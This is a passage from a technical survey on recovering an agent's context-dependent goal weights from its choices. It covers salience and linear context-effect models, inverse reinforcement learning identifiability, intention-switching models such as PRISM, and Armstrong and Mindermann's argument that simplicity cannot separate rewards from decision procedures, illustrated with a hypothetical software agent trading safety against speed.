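where Δₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of wₖxₖ on offer, and g is an increasing function. People attend more to the goals on which their options differ most.

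These two rules can rank the same two options differently. Suppose release plan x scores 12 on safety and 1 on speed, plan y scores 9 and 3, and both base weights are 1. With fixed weights, x is better by 3 − 2 = 1.

- **Focusing:** The ranges are 3 for safety and 2 for speed. If g(Δ) = Δ, these are also the weights, and x is better by 3×3 − 2×2 = 5.
- **Salience:** The averages are 10.5 for safety and 2 for speed. For x, the salience of safety is 1.5/22.5, or about 0.07, and the salience of speed is 1/3. For y, they are about 0.08 and 0.2. Speed is more salient for both plans, so with δ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5 and 1, and y is better by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

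At precision 1, the agent picks x 99% of the time under focusing and 38% under salience.

A menu with 20 added to both speed scores would separate the two rules even if the observer didn't know δ or g. The range is still 2, so focusing predicts the same choice as before. But the difference between 21 and 23 hardly stands out, so safety becomes the salient goal and the salience rule favours x by 3 − 1 = 2. This test only makes sense if the scores have a meaningful zero, as prices and travel times do. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models don't have one.

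An observer who knows σ can easily recover the rest of the salience rule. In this example, the exchange rate is 2 whenever safety is salient for both options and 0.5 whenever speed is. The base rate is the square root of the product of these two rates, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, and δ is the square root of the smaller rate divided by the larger, √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

Ellis and Masatlioglu (2022), in *Choice with endogenous categorization*, show that salience belongs to a larger family of rules. In their model, the framing of a decision affects how the agent sorts the options into categories, and the category affects how the agent evaluates them. Under the salience rule, options belong to the same category if the same goal is salient for them, and the exchange rate jumps at the boundary between categories. Loss aversion, status quo bias and present bias also fit the model. Ellis and Masatlioglu give axioms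 for the whole family and for Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory of consumer choice. Since the axioms are conditions on choices, an observer can use them to check whether an agent follows the salience rule without data on the agent's attention.

### A linear rule and its identification condition

Salience and focusing both specify in advance which way the options push the weights. Tomlinson and Benson, in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, estimate this from the data instead. They assume that each option contributes separately to the context effect, that its contribution shrinks in proportion to the size of the menu, and that the contributions are linear in the options' features. The weights for a menu C are then

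w(C) = θ + A x_C

Here θ is the list of base weights, x_C is the average of the options' features, and A is a matrix. The entry of A in row p and column q is how much the weight on feature p changes when the menu's average of feature q rises by 1. A model with d features has d base weights and d² entries in A, so it has 6 unknowns for two features and 110 for ten.

In their restaurant example, the features are price, speed of service and wine selection, and the base weights are (−1, 1, 1). Only two entries of A are nonzero. They lower the weight on speed by 1 and raise the weight on wine by 1 when the average price rises by 1. These numbers imply the following choices.

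| Menu | Average price | Weights on price, speed and wine | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express, Quick Taco | −1 | (−1, 2, 0) | Burger Express, 88% |
| Burger Express, Steak Deluxe | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) | Burger Express, 88% |
| Steak Deluxe, Château Caviar | 1 | (−1, 0, 2) | Château Caviar, 88% |

The context effect reverses the last choice. Steak Deluxe has features (1, 0, 1) and Château Caviar has (1, −3, 2). With the base weights, their values would be 0 and −2, and the diner would pick Steak Deluxe 88% of the time. With the adjusted weights, the values are 1 and 3, favoring Château Caviar.

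To see what choices reveal about θ and A, take the log of an option's choice probability and subtract the average log probability over the menu. For option i in menu C, Tomlinson and Benson show that the result is

β(i, C) = (θ + A x_C)·(xᵢ − x_C)

Unlimited data would give the left-hand side exactly. The right-hand side is linear in the unknowns, so each option in each menu provides one linear equation. The rule is identified if and only if these equations have a single solution, which requires

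span{(x_C, 1) ⊗ (xᵢ − x_C)} = ℝ^(d² + d)

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second. In words, the observed menus must supply as many independent equations as there are unknowns.

With two features, that means six independent equations. A menu of two options gives only one, because the options differ from their average by equal and opposite amounts, so the observer needs at least six such menus. Three menus of three options can also be enough. For d features, the observer also needs menus with d + 1 affinely independent averages, which for two features means three averages that do not lie on a single line.

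The same condition applies if x_C describes the stakes and the audience instead of the average option. Low-stakes internal work and high-stakes public work are then two points, and infinitely many linear rules fit the weights at both. High-stakes internal work adds a third point that isn't on the line between them. If the rule is linear, the weights in these three contexts determine the weights in the fourth, low-stakes public work.

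A limitation is that θ + A x_C is the weights multiplied by precision, so if people choose more carelessly from some menus, perhaps because the options are harder to compare, the fitted matrix will show this as a change in what they value.

The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) doesn't use features, so it needs a different kind of variation. Each option raises or lowers the utility of each of the others. With n options there are n(n − 1) − 1 unknowns, or 89 for ten. A model that let every menu have its own effects would have 4,097 unknowns for ten options and would need data from every possible menu.

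They prove that the 89 numbers are identified if the data include every menu of two different sizes, at least one of which is neither 2 nor n. Menus of a single size are never enough. For example, suppose one option's utility is always 2 higher than the rest, while another option gains 1 from each competitor. In a menu of three, the second option has two competitors and also gains 2, so choices from these menus can't distinguish the two. But when each is paired with one of the rest, the first is chosen 88% of the time and the second 73%.

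The linear rule can be identified even when all menus are the same size. It was identified in a sushi survey that Tomlinson and Benson used, where every menu had ten items. The rule treats sushi with the same features in the same way, so choices involving one item also give information about others. This assumption about features replaces the extra menus that Seshadri and colleagues rely on.

### The linear rule on real data

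Tomlinson and Benson fitted their model to seven datasets on choices such as hotels, cars and sushi, and to 13 on who contacts whom in social networks. The linear rule fitted significantly better than fixed weights in four of the seven choice datasets and all 13 network datasets. As a check, they also fitted it to simulated data, where it improved the fit only when the simulated agents had context effects.

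Differences between people could explain some of this, because a population with several sets of fixed weights can also appear to show context effects. Tomlinson and Benson therefore compared a more flexible version of their model with a mixture of fixed weights. The flexible version fitted significantly better in three of the seven datasets and again in all 13 networks, so a mixture of that size doesn't explain all of the apparent context effects.

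The identification condition held for all the networks but for only three of the other seven datasets. In a survey on alternative-fuel cars, for example, the choices gave 449 independent equations for 462 unknowns. The fitting procedure still produced a single answer because it penalizes large parameters, but the penalty determined the combinations of parameters that the choices could not.

The car survey also had some of the largest context effects. When a menu contained more trucks, people seemed to put more weight on a vehicle's being a truck, and the same was true of vans and station wagons. Tomlinson and Benson found this suspicious and checked the survey's design. The researchers who ran it had shown people vehicles similar to the one each person already planned to buy. Truck buyers therefore saw more trucks, which would produce this pattern even if the menus had no effect on anyone's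 weights.

This problem is separate from identification. An observer could have all 462 equations and still mistake the way people were matched with menus for the effect of the menus. Data from hotel booking sites have the same problem because the sites choose which hotels to show to whom. The sushi survey is better evidence because its menus were random. People who saw oilier menus were more averse to oily sushi, a highly significant effect. None of the other four largest effects was significant when tested alone.

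### Separating types of driver with prices

Price changes can provide the variation an observer needs if they are unrelated to what buyers want. In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari use them to study how drivers choose two insurance deductibles, one for collision cover and one for comprehensive cover. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. Cattaneo, Ma and Masatlioglu restate the argument in *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences*.

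The drivers fall into two types, which evaluate risk with different utility functions. Each driver uses the same function for both kinds of cover. Drivers of the same type differ only in one number, their aversion to risk, and the price of each kind of cover sets a cutoff on that number. A driver picks high deductibles for both kinds only if their risk aversion is below both cutoffs, so only the lower cutoff affects that choice.

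Now suppose that the collision cutoff is the lower one for the first type, and the comprehensive cutoff is the lower one for the second. A small change in the collision price will affect only drivers of the first type. If α is their share of the population and f(v) is the density of their risk aversion at the cutoff v, the response per unit of change in the cutoff is

α f(v)

The observer can trace the whole curve by repeating this at other prices. A density has a total area of 1, so the area under the curve is α. For example, if 60% of drivers are of the first type and their risk aversion is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the response is 0.6 everywhere.

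The assumption that every driver uses one function for both kinds of cover is a version of the fixed-weights view. Cattaneo and colleagues doubt this assumption, partly because studies have found that the same person takes different risks in gambling, investing and business. They add a third type of driver, who uses the first function for collision cover and the second for comprehensive. These switchers respond to both prices, so the response to a price no longer measures the share of one type. Suppose that 50% of drivers are of the first type, 30% are of the second and 20% are switchers. Suppose also that half of the switchers accept the high comprehensive deductible at its current price, whatever their attitude to collision risk. The response to the collision price is then 0.5 + 0.2×0.5 = 0.6, the same as if 60% were of the first type and nobody switched.

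Cattaneo and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a jump in how drivers respond to the collision price. The observer varies the comprehensive price around the point where the first type's two cutoffs are equal. First-type drivers respond to the collision price when their comprehensive cutoff is slightly above their collision cutoff, but not when it is slightly below. Switchers respond almost equally in both cases. In the example, the response drops from 0.6 to 0.1, and the difference of 0.5 is the share of the first type. The same procedure gives 0.3 for the second type, which leaves 0.2 for the switchers.

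This would not work if the two prices always moved together, because the observer could never vary one cutoff while holding the other fixed, the same problem that arose with stakes and audience. It would also fail if insurers charged higher prices to more cautious drivers, because a change in price would then come with a change in who was buying, as with the trucks.

Even with ideal prices, the result does not identify a full weight rule. It shows how many drivers switch between these two functions, but not which ones or what they would do when insuring a house. The analyst also has to know the form of both functions. If some drivers never consider all the deductibles, the jump gives only the first type's share multiplied by the proportion of drivers who do.

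### Testing the rule on new contexts

All of these results assume a form for the rule, and predictions about unobserved contexts can depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose the software agent's exchange rate is 1 when the stakes are 0 and 2 when they are 1. When the stakes are 10, the rate will be 11 if it rises by 1 with each unit increase in the stakes, but 1,024 if it doubles.

An observer can't avoid the problem by assuming less, because if every menu can have any weights at all, choices from the observed menus give no information about the weights in others. Similarly, Dietrich and List note that if their own framework's list of possible properties includes "being this option in this context", the framework can explain any choices, but the explanation is useless for prediction. They add that ordinary preference theory has the same weakness, because describing the options finely enough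 can make any choices look consistent.

Defenders of weight rules can reply that the assumed form is testable. In the example with stakes, the two rules predict rates of 3 and 4 when the stakes are 2, so measuring the rate there would rule out at least one of them. The linear rule can be tested the same way. Suppose that a menu's average price and average speed each affect the weight on wine. Tomlinson and Benson point out that three measurements of this weight determine what it must be at any other average speed: two in menus that differ only in average price, and one in a menu where only the average speed differs from zero. If a fourth menu gives a different weight from the predicted one, the rule is wrong.

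Tomlinson and Benson found real cases where the linear rule was wrong. On MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, two features of the menu each had a roughly linear effect on the weight that users gave to shared contacts, but the two lines had different intercepts, which the rule doesn't allow. In emails from the energy company Enron, the effects weren't linear at all. The more flexible version of the model was designed to handle different intercepts. With six features, it has 78 unknowns, compared with 42 in the simpler version, and Tomlinson and Benson left the question of when choices identify it to future work.

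The rules also had some success at predicting choices left out of the fit. Tomlinson and Benson scored each prediction by where the option the person chose came in the model's ranking, from 0 for first to 1 for last. The linear rule did significantly better than fixed weights in two of the seven general datasets and nine of the 13 networks. On MathOverflow, the average score was 0.137 with fixed weights, 0.113 with the linear rule and 0.110 with the flexible version. The linear rule brought no gain on sushi, the only survey with random menus, where the average was 0.273 with fixed weights and 0.274 with the linear rule.

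The car survey was one of the two successes among the general datasets. Its test choices were a random sample from the same survey, so the people in them had also seen vehicles like the ones they wanted. If a rule's apparent context effect only reflects this matching, the rule will pass such a test but fail when people are shown vehicles at random. The network tests were somewhat harder because the model had to predict later contacts from earlier ones.

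A better test would assign the agent to contexts at random and leave out whole contexts, such as low-stakes public work. In the earlier example, the software agent's rate in that context was either 2 or 1, depending on whether stakes and audience act independently. With precision and speed weight both at 1, the agent would give up 1.5 units of speed for a unit of safety 62% of the time if the rate is 2 and 38% if it is 1. A hundred choices would usually be enough to tell which rate is right. They wouldn't show what the agent does when the stakes are higher than any in the data, where a rule that has passed every test so far might still level off or reverse.

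## Recovering changing weights from sequences of actions

So far, we have treated each choice separately, but many agents' actions affect the situations they face later. For example, a software agent that works carefully gives up some speed now for a safer program later. To infer its goal weights, an observer has to separate an action's immediate effects from its later ones.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward an agent pursues from its sequences of actions. It describes the world as a set of *states*. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a *reward* r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with some probability. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. As before, the reward can be a weighted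 sum of scores on several goals.

The choice rule is still the logit model, but the value of an action now includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Economists attribute the randomness in an agent's choices to private shocks to its utility, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks and the bonus have matching scales, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations.

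### One policy in one environment

Suppose the software agent's program is either safe or fragile. Careful work makes it safe the next day and quick work makes it fragile, whatever its state today. Safety scores 1 on every day that the program is safe, and speed scores 1 on every day that the agent works quickly. Careful work therefore costs the agent the speed weight w₂ today and gains it the safety weight w₁ tomorrow. Today's action makes no difference after that, so the log-odds of careful work are

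b(γw₁ − w₂)

If precision is 1 and γ is 0.5, an agent that works carefully 73% of the time must have 0.5w₁ − w₂ = 1. The weights (2, 0), (4, 1) and (6, 2) all fit, so the agent may care only about safety, or its safety-to-speed rate may be 4 or 3. The weights (0, −1) also fit, and they describe an agent that doesn't care whether the program is safe but dislikes quick work in itself.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a policy. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

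r(s, a) = (1/b) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a may lead to. Any two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ by a *potential term*,

h(s) − γ E[h(s′)]

where h can be any function of the state. In the example, setting h to 4 in the safe state and 2 in the fragile state turns the weights (2, 0) into (4, 1). A potential term has no effect on behaviour because the agent gains h in each state and then pays back the discounted h of the next one. Over a whole path everything cancels except the h of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

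With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n free. The example has two free numbers. One sets the overall level of reward, which never affects behaviour, and the other is the trade-off between safety and speed that the observer wanted to find.

An observer learns even less from an agent that makes no mistakes. The log-odds of noisy choices show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. As Cao and colleagues note, a reward that is the same for every action would also explain that behaviour.

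### What other environments add

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about the reward that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. In their model, the agent makes no mistakes and the reward depends only on the state. As with single choices, no experiment can reveal the reward's scale or zero point, but Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The remaining ambiguity arises because the agent's behavior in one environment doesn't reveal everything else about the reward, and the observer can remove it by changing the environment.

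They prove this for an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments.

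Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, each of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.97 with the better of two random ways of drawing mazes, and 0.27 with an algorithm that picked each maze to rule out as many rewards as possible. An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller rewards, so the random mazes might not have revealed them.

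Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent with noisy choices in two environments can be enough to recover its reward. The environments may differ in the discount factor or in where the actions lead, provided that the reward is the same in both. One environment with a deadline can also be enough. The agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches, and if its reward stays the same, the change shows how much it values the future. The table gives the probability of careful work for three sets of weights that fit the original choices.

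| Weights on safety and speed | Original environment | Discount factor of 0.9 | Careful work succeeds half the time | Last day before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 73% | 86% | 62% | 50% |
| (4, 1) | 73% | 93% | 50% | 27% |
| (0, −1) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Any one of the last three columns, together with the original environment, gives two equations for the two weights. For example, if the agent works carefully 50% of the time when careful work often fails, then 0.25w₁ − w₂ = 0. Solving this together with 0.5w₁ − w₂ = 1 gives weights of (4, 1).

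These results also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the reward could depend on the next state too, adding h(s) − γh(s′) to it would not change the agent's behaviour under any transitions. The observer could then detect the added term only by seeing the agent act under a different discount factor.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into one that an observer can check. Applying the formula for r(s, a) in each environment gives two expressions for the same reward. Setting them equal gives a linear equation for each action in each state, and the unknowns are the n values of v in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

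rank [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)] = 2n − 1

where the matrix has one such row of blocks for each action a, I is the identity matrix, and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. In the two-state example the rank has to be 3, and each change of discount factor or transitions in the table achieves this.

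The condition seems easy to meet in environments without much structure. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems, each with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid by observing agents whose moves went astray at random 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

In practice an observer must estimate the transition probabilities, and tiny errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't. The matrix's second smallest singular value measures how close it is to losing rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require this value to exceed ε√(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂), where ε bounds the error in the estimated transition matrices. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.028. Below it, the two environments may be too similar for the observer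 to identify the reward, or the reward may be only weakly identified.

### Contexts that the agent can't influence

An observer who can see the context can handle changing weights by making the context part of the state. The reward is then one fixed function whose weights can depend on the context. The software agent's state would include today's audience as well as the condition of the program.

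However, Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can't fully recover the reward if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, whose next value depends only on its current value and not on the agent's actions. This holds no matter how many agents and environments the observer sees. Contexts are often exogenous, because an agent usually can't control who its audience is or how high the stakes are.

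Their proof also shows what stays free. Write the reward in context c as

r(s, c, a) = w(c)·f(s, a) + k(c)

where f(s, a) lists the scores on each goal. The agent receives k(c) whatever it does, so its choices give no information about k(c), and the observer can add a different constant in every context. This doesn't affect the exchange rates between goals. An observer may learn how the software agent trades safety against speed in public and in internal work, but not whether it likes working in public. That becomes a serious gap if the agent later gets to choose its own audience.

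Finding the exchange rates is also harder than it looks from the formula, because the agent's choice today depends on tomorrow's weights. Suppose the speed weight is always 1, while the safety weight is 2 on internal days and 6 on public days. If each day has a 50% chance of being public, regardless of earlier days, the expected safety weight tomorrow is 4. With γ at 0.5, the log-odds of careful work are 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, whether today is internal or public. An observer would see the agent work carefully 73% of the time in both contexts and might conclude that context doesn't affect the weights, even though the safety weight is three times as high on public days.

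Changing the mix of contexts would reveal the effect. If three quarters of the days were public, the average safety weight would be 5 and careful work would rise to 82%, while an agent whose safety weight was always 4 would stay at 73%. Rolland and colleagues found something similar in a simulated grid where a random wind pushed the agent in one of four directions. Observing each additional agent under a different mix of winds revealed more about the reward, up to four agents. They conjecture that the number of agents needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

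The four agents were enough to predict behaviour under a new mix of winds, even though they did not determine a unique reward. In general, an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment if watching it there would add no information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues also tested this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two environments gave them only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, but every reward that fitted the behaviour in those two still gave the right policy in a third, where productivity varied far more.

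Knowing the goals helps even more. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify the three weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1, from two environments. This works only because the weights are the same at every productivity level and the reward has no separate free constant for each level.

### Weights that differ between environments

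All of these theorems assume that the reward function is the same in every environment. This assumption can fail for an agent with context-dependent weights if changing the environment also changes the context. Suppose the original choices came from internal work, and the environment where careful work succeeds half the time is public. The agent works carefully 73% of the time in internal work and 50% in public. An observer who assumes fixed weights will infer (4, 1) in both. But an agent with weights (2, 0) in internal work, where it ignores speed, and (2, 0.5) in public would behave the same way. The two agents would differ on the last day of an internal project, when the one with fixed weights works carefully 27% of the time and the other 50%.

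With more states and actions, the observer may at least notice that something is wrong, because Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no single reward may fit both policies. A grid of 100 squares with four actions gives 400 equations for only 200 unknowns, so most changes in the reward would produce a contradiction. The observer couldn't tell from the contradiction what had changed, and the obvious next step, giving each environment its own reward, would bring back all the ambiguity of a single environment.

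An observer can use a deadline to identify a fixed reward, but if the reward can change every day, each day has its own free potential term. A ten-day project with two states then has 20 free numbers. To recover the weights, the observer has to assume something about how they change.

### Weights that drift or switch

One option is to assume that weights change gradually, as Ashwood and colleagues did in their 2022 method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) describe the method's reward as a combination of maps whose weights vary smoothly, where each map shows how rewarding every location is for one goal. They object that animals seem to switch between distinct strategies instead.

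Whether the observer assumes that weights drift or switch matters most when the agent's choices provide little information. Suppose the software agent's safety-to-speed rate is 1 on Monday and 4 on Thursday, and the observer learns little from its choices in between. If the observer penalizes squared changes from one day to the next, the best path is 1, 2, 3, 4, with a penalty of 3 instead of 9 for a single jump. If the observer penalizes the number of changes, a single jump is best, and Tuesday's rate is either 1 or 4. With precision and the speed weight both set to 1, an agent whose weights drift would give up 1.5 units of speed for a unit of safety 62% of the time on Tuesday. If its weights jump, it would do so 38% of the time at a rate of 1 or 92% of the time at a rate of 4.

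Switching models assume that the agent has a small number of reward functions, often called *intentions*, and follows one at a time. The intention is a hidden context, and the observer has to infer both the rewards and which one is active at each step. Sheng and colleagues compare three ways of modelling the switches:

- **Hierarchical inverse Q-learning** makes the chance of a switch depend only on the current intention. It can't represent an agent that gives up after repeated failures, because it has no memory of them.
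- **SWIRL** (Ke and colleagues, 2025) adds the agent's recent states, but the size of the problem grows quickly. In a maze with 127 locations, remembering just two states requires 127², or 16,129, combined states.
- **PRISM**, the model that Sheng and colleagues propose, uses a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from each step to the next, to estimate the probability of each intention.

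They first tested PRISM on a simulated agent in a 5-by-5 grid. The agent headed for a goal but became more frustrated each time it met a barrier. After c barriers, its chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner was 0.15c, capped at 0.9. Given 1,024 trajectories, PRISM predicted unseen behaviour slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning, and it inferred the reward the agent pursued after giving up more accurately.

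They then applied PRISM to data from ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. With three intentions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring, PRISM had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These figures are presumably averages per step, which would mean that the mice's actual moves had a typical probability of about 52% under PRISM and 48% under SWIRL. Earlier studies with SWIRL and dynamic inverse reinforcement learning had found the same three intentions in these data, so the intentions don't depend on how the weights are assumed to change.

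The advantage in prediction may be partly an artefact. In both experiments, the network's input at each step includes the agent's action at that step. For example, an agent might turn left or right at random, and a model might have one intention that favours left 90% of the time and another that favours right 90% of the time. A network that sees each turn can select the intention that favours it, so the model gives every action a probability of 90%. Its average log-likelihood per action would be −0.11, although no forecast made without seeing the turn could be expected to beat −0.69. If Sheng and colleagues calculated their test scores with the same inputs, the scores overstate how well PRISM predicts. A penalty on rapid switching limited the problem in the labyrinth, but they set the penalty to zero in the grid.

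Switching between intentions also leaves the original ambiguity in place. Each intention has its own policy in a single environment, so it has its own potential term. With three intentions and 127 locations, 381 numbers remain free, and the fitting procedure determines which of the rewards that fit is recovered. This ambiguity doesn't affect the policies that Sheng and colleagues label "water", "home" and "explore", but it would affect predictions for a labyrinth with different passages.

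### The fewest switches

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times, without fixing the number of intentions in advance. Their algorithm starts on the last day and works backwards, extending the period for as long as a single reward can explain it. It then records a switch and starts a new period. They prove that no other explanation has fewer switches and that the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

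Suppose the software agent has a ten-day project and works carefully 73% of the time on the first nine days but 27% on the last. The agent may have disliked quick work for nine days, with weights (0, −1), and then come to like it, with weights (0, 1). But the fixed weights (4, 1) also explain all ten days, because a safe program is worth nothing to the agent after the project ends. The algorithm would choose the fixed weights because they require no switch. This preference for simplicity is sensible, but it is an assumption, and the algorithm would infer the wrong weights for an agent whose weights really did change on the last day.

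Knowing the smallest number of switches also doesn't always determine when they happened or which weights changed. Suppose a five-day project has careful-work rates of 50%, 73%, 73%, 73% and 27%. Weights of (4, 1) explain the rates on every day except the first, so the observer needs one switch. The agent may have put a weight of 2 on speed on the first day, or its speed weight may always have been 1 and its safety weight 2 until the end of the second day. Both explanations fit exactly. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm would place the switch after the first day, because it always puts switches as early as the data allow.

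Shehab and colleagues' model also differs from PRISM in what the agent knows. Their agent plans with full knowledge of how its reward will change, while PRISM's plans as if its current intention will last forever. Suppose an agent's safety weight will rise from 4 to 8 tomorrow and its speed weight is always 1. If the agent foresees the rise, it works carefully 95% of the time today, and if it doesn't, 73%. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent has no foresight would conclude from the 95% that the weight changed a day earlier than it did. The inferred weights therefore depend on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions as well as about how its weights change.

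### Changed weights or a missing state variable

Finding several intentions isn't strong evidence that an agent's weights change. In the labyrinth, a mouse could get water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that always put the same weight on water would go to the port, drink, and then do something else until water was available again. PRISM's input doesn't include the time since the last drink, so it could represent this behaviour as a switch from "water" to "home" or "explore". If the observer added that time to the state, a single set of weights might explain much of the switching.

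The same doubt applies more strongly to Sheng and colleagues' third experiment, on recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely. PRISM divided the recordings into approach, grasp, carry and idle phases. Someone whose only goal is to move a cup still has to approach it, grasp it and carry it, in that order. The phases are useful for describing the task, but they don't show that the operator's priorities changed.

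A hidden context may therefore repeat information that the observer already has, such as the time or the stage of the task. The observer could test this by adding that information to a fixed-weights model and checking whether hidden contexts still improve its predictions. Changing the environment would be a stronger test. If the water came back after 30 seconds instead of 90, a mouse with fixed weights would learn to return sooner. A model that had learned when mice switch intentions under the 90-second rule would mispredict when the mouse returns.

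### Goals that the observer doesn't know

So far the observer has known what the goals are. Shehab and colleagues also consider the case in which both the goals and the weights are unknown. They write the reward on day t as

r_t = U α_t

where each column of U gives the scores on one goal and α_t lists that day's weights. They then look for the smallest number of goals that can explain the policy. This number may be well defined, but the goals themselves aren't. For any invertible matrix M, the goals UM with weights M⁻¹α_t give exactly the same reward every day.

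For example, suppose one observer describes the software agent as having weights on safety and speed of (1, 1) in internal work and (4, 1) in public. Another observer might describe the same agent as caring about total quality (safety plus speed) and speed. On these two goals, the weights are (1, 0) in internal work and (4, −3) in public. The first observer reports that the agent cares more about safety in public and just as much about speed, while the second reports that it starts to dislike speed. Both descriptions give the same rewards in each context, so no choice in any environment could settle the disagreement.

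## The view that choices cannot separate weights from the way of deciding

All the methods so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its weights into choices, for example by following the logit formula or by planning ahead with a known discount factor. But real agents also misjudge risks, overlook options and put off unpleasant work. According to the third view, an observer who knows nothing about the decision procedure can't work out the weights, however many choices they see.

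Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the formal argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat the decision procedure as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so the agent's behaviour is π = p(R). They assume the observer knows the environment and what the agent does in every state, which is far more than any real observer knows. Watching for longer would therefore reveal nothing new, and the observer only has to work out which procedure and reward produced the behaviour.

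### Every behaviour fits every reward

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some procedure turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, because the procedure can ignore the reward and always return π.

Suppose the software agent works carefully in public and quickly on internal projects. We would like to explain this by how much it cares about safety and speed, but at least three other explanations fit perfectly:

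- The agent has no goals. It follows a fixed rule to work carefully in public and quickly otherwise.
- It gets a reward of 1 for exactly these actions and 0 for any others, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It gets a reward of −1 for exactly these actions and 0 for any others, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Amin and Singh showed that an observer can remove most of the ambiguity about a reward by changing the environment, but they assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, between the reward and the way of deciding, can remain after any number of new environments, because a decision procedure that ignores the reward can produce any behaviour in each of them.

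This is also a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. A helper's *regret* is how far its result falls short of the best achievable one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward fits the agent's behaviour, the observer can't rule that one out.

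### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help the observer rule these ones out, even if they seem contrived. Scientists use the same principle to choose between theories that fit the same data.

They measure the complexity of a procedure and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. The argument has three steps:

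1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its procedure to its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to output the policy.
2. A program for the policy needs only another short instruction to output any of the three odd explanations. For the second one, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 whenever the action matches the policy.
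3. The odd explanations are therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most c, the length of the extra instructions.

The same approach shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any procedure p, define −p as the procedure that applies p to the negative of the reward it receives. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program for the negated pair needs only two extra minus signs. An agent that competently pursues safety is therefore about as simple to describe as one that hates safety but always acts against its own preferences.

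The size of c depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Explanations that are about equally simple can also differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But if an observer relied on such small differences in length, their conclusion about what the agent wants would depend on the choice of language.

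Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the odd ones. A sensible explanation of human choices has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of someone's behaviour doesn't settle which explanation of it is sensible. The conjecture is plausible, but hard to prove without a definition of "sensible". Even if it is false, the sensible explanation only ties with the odd ones in complexity, so it still can't be selected for its simplicity.

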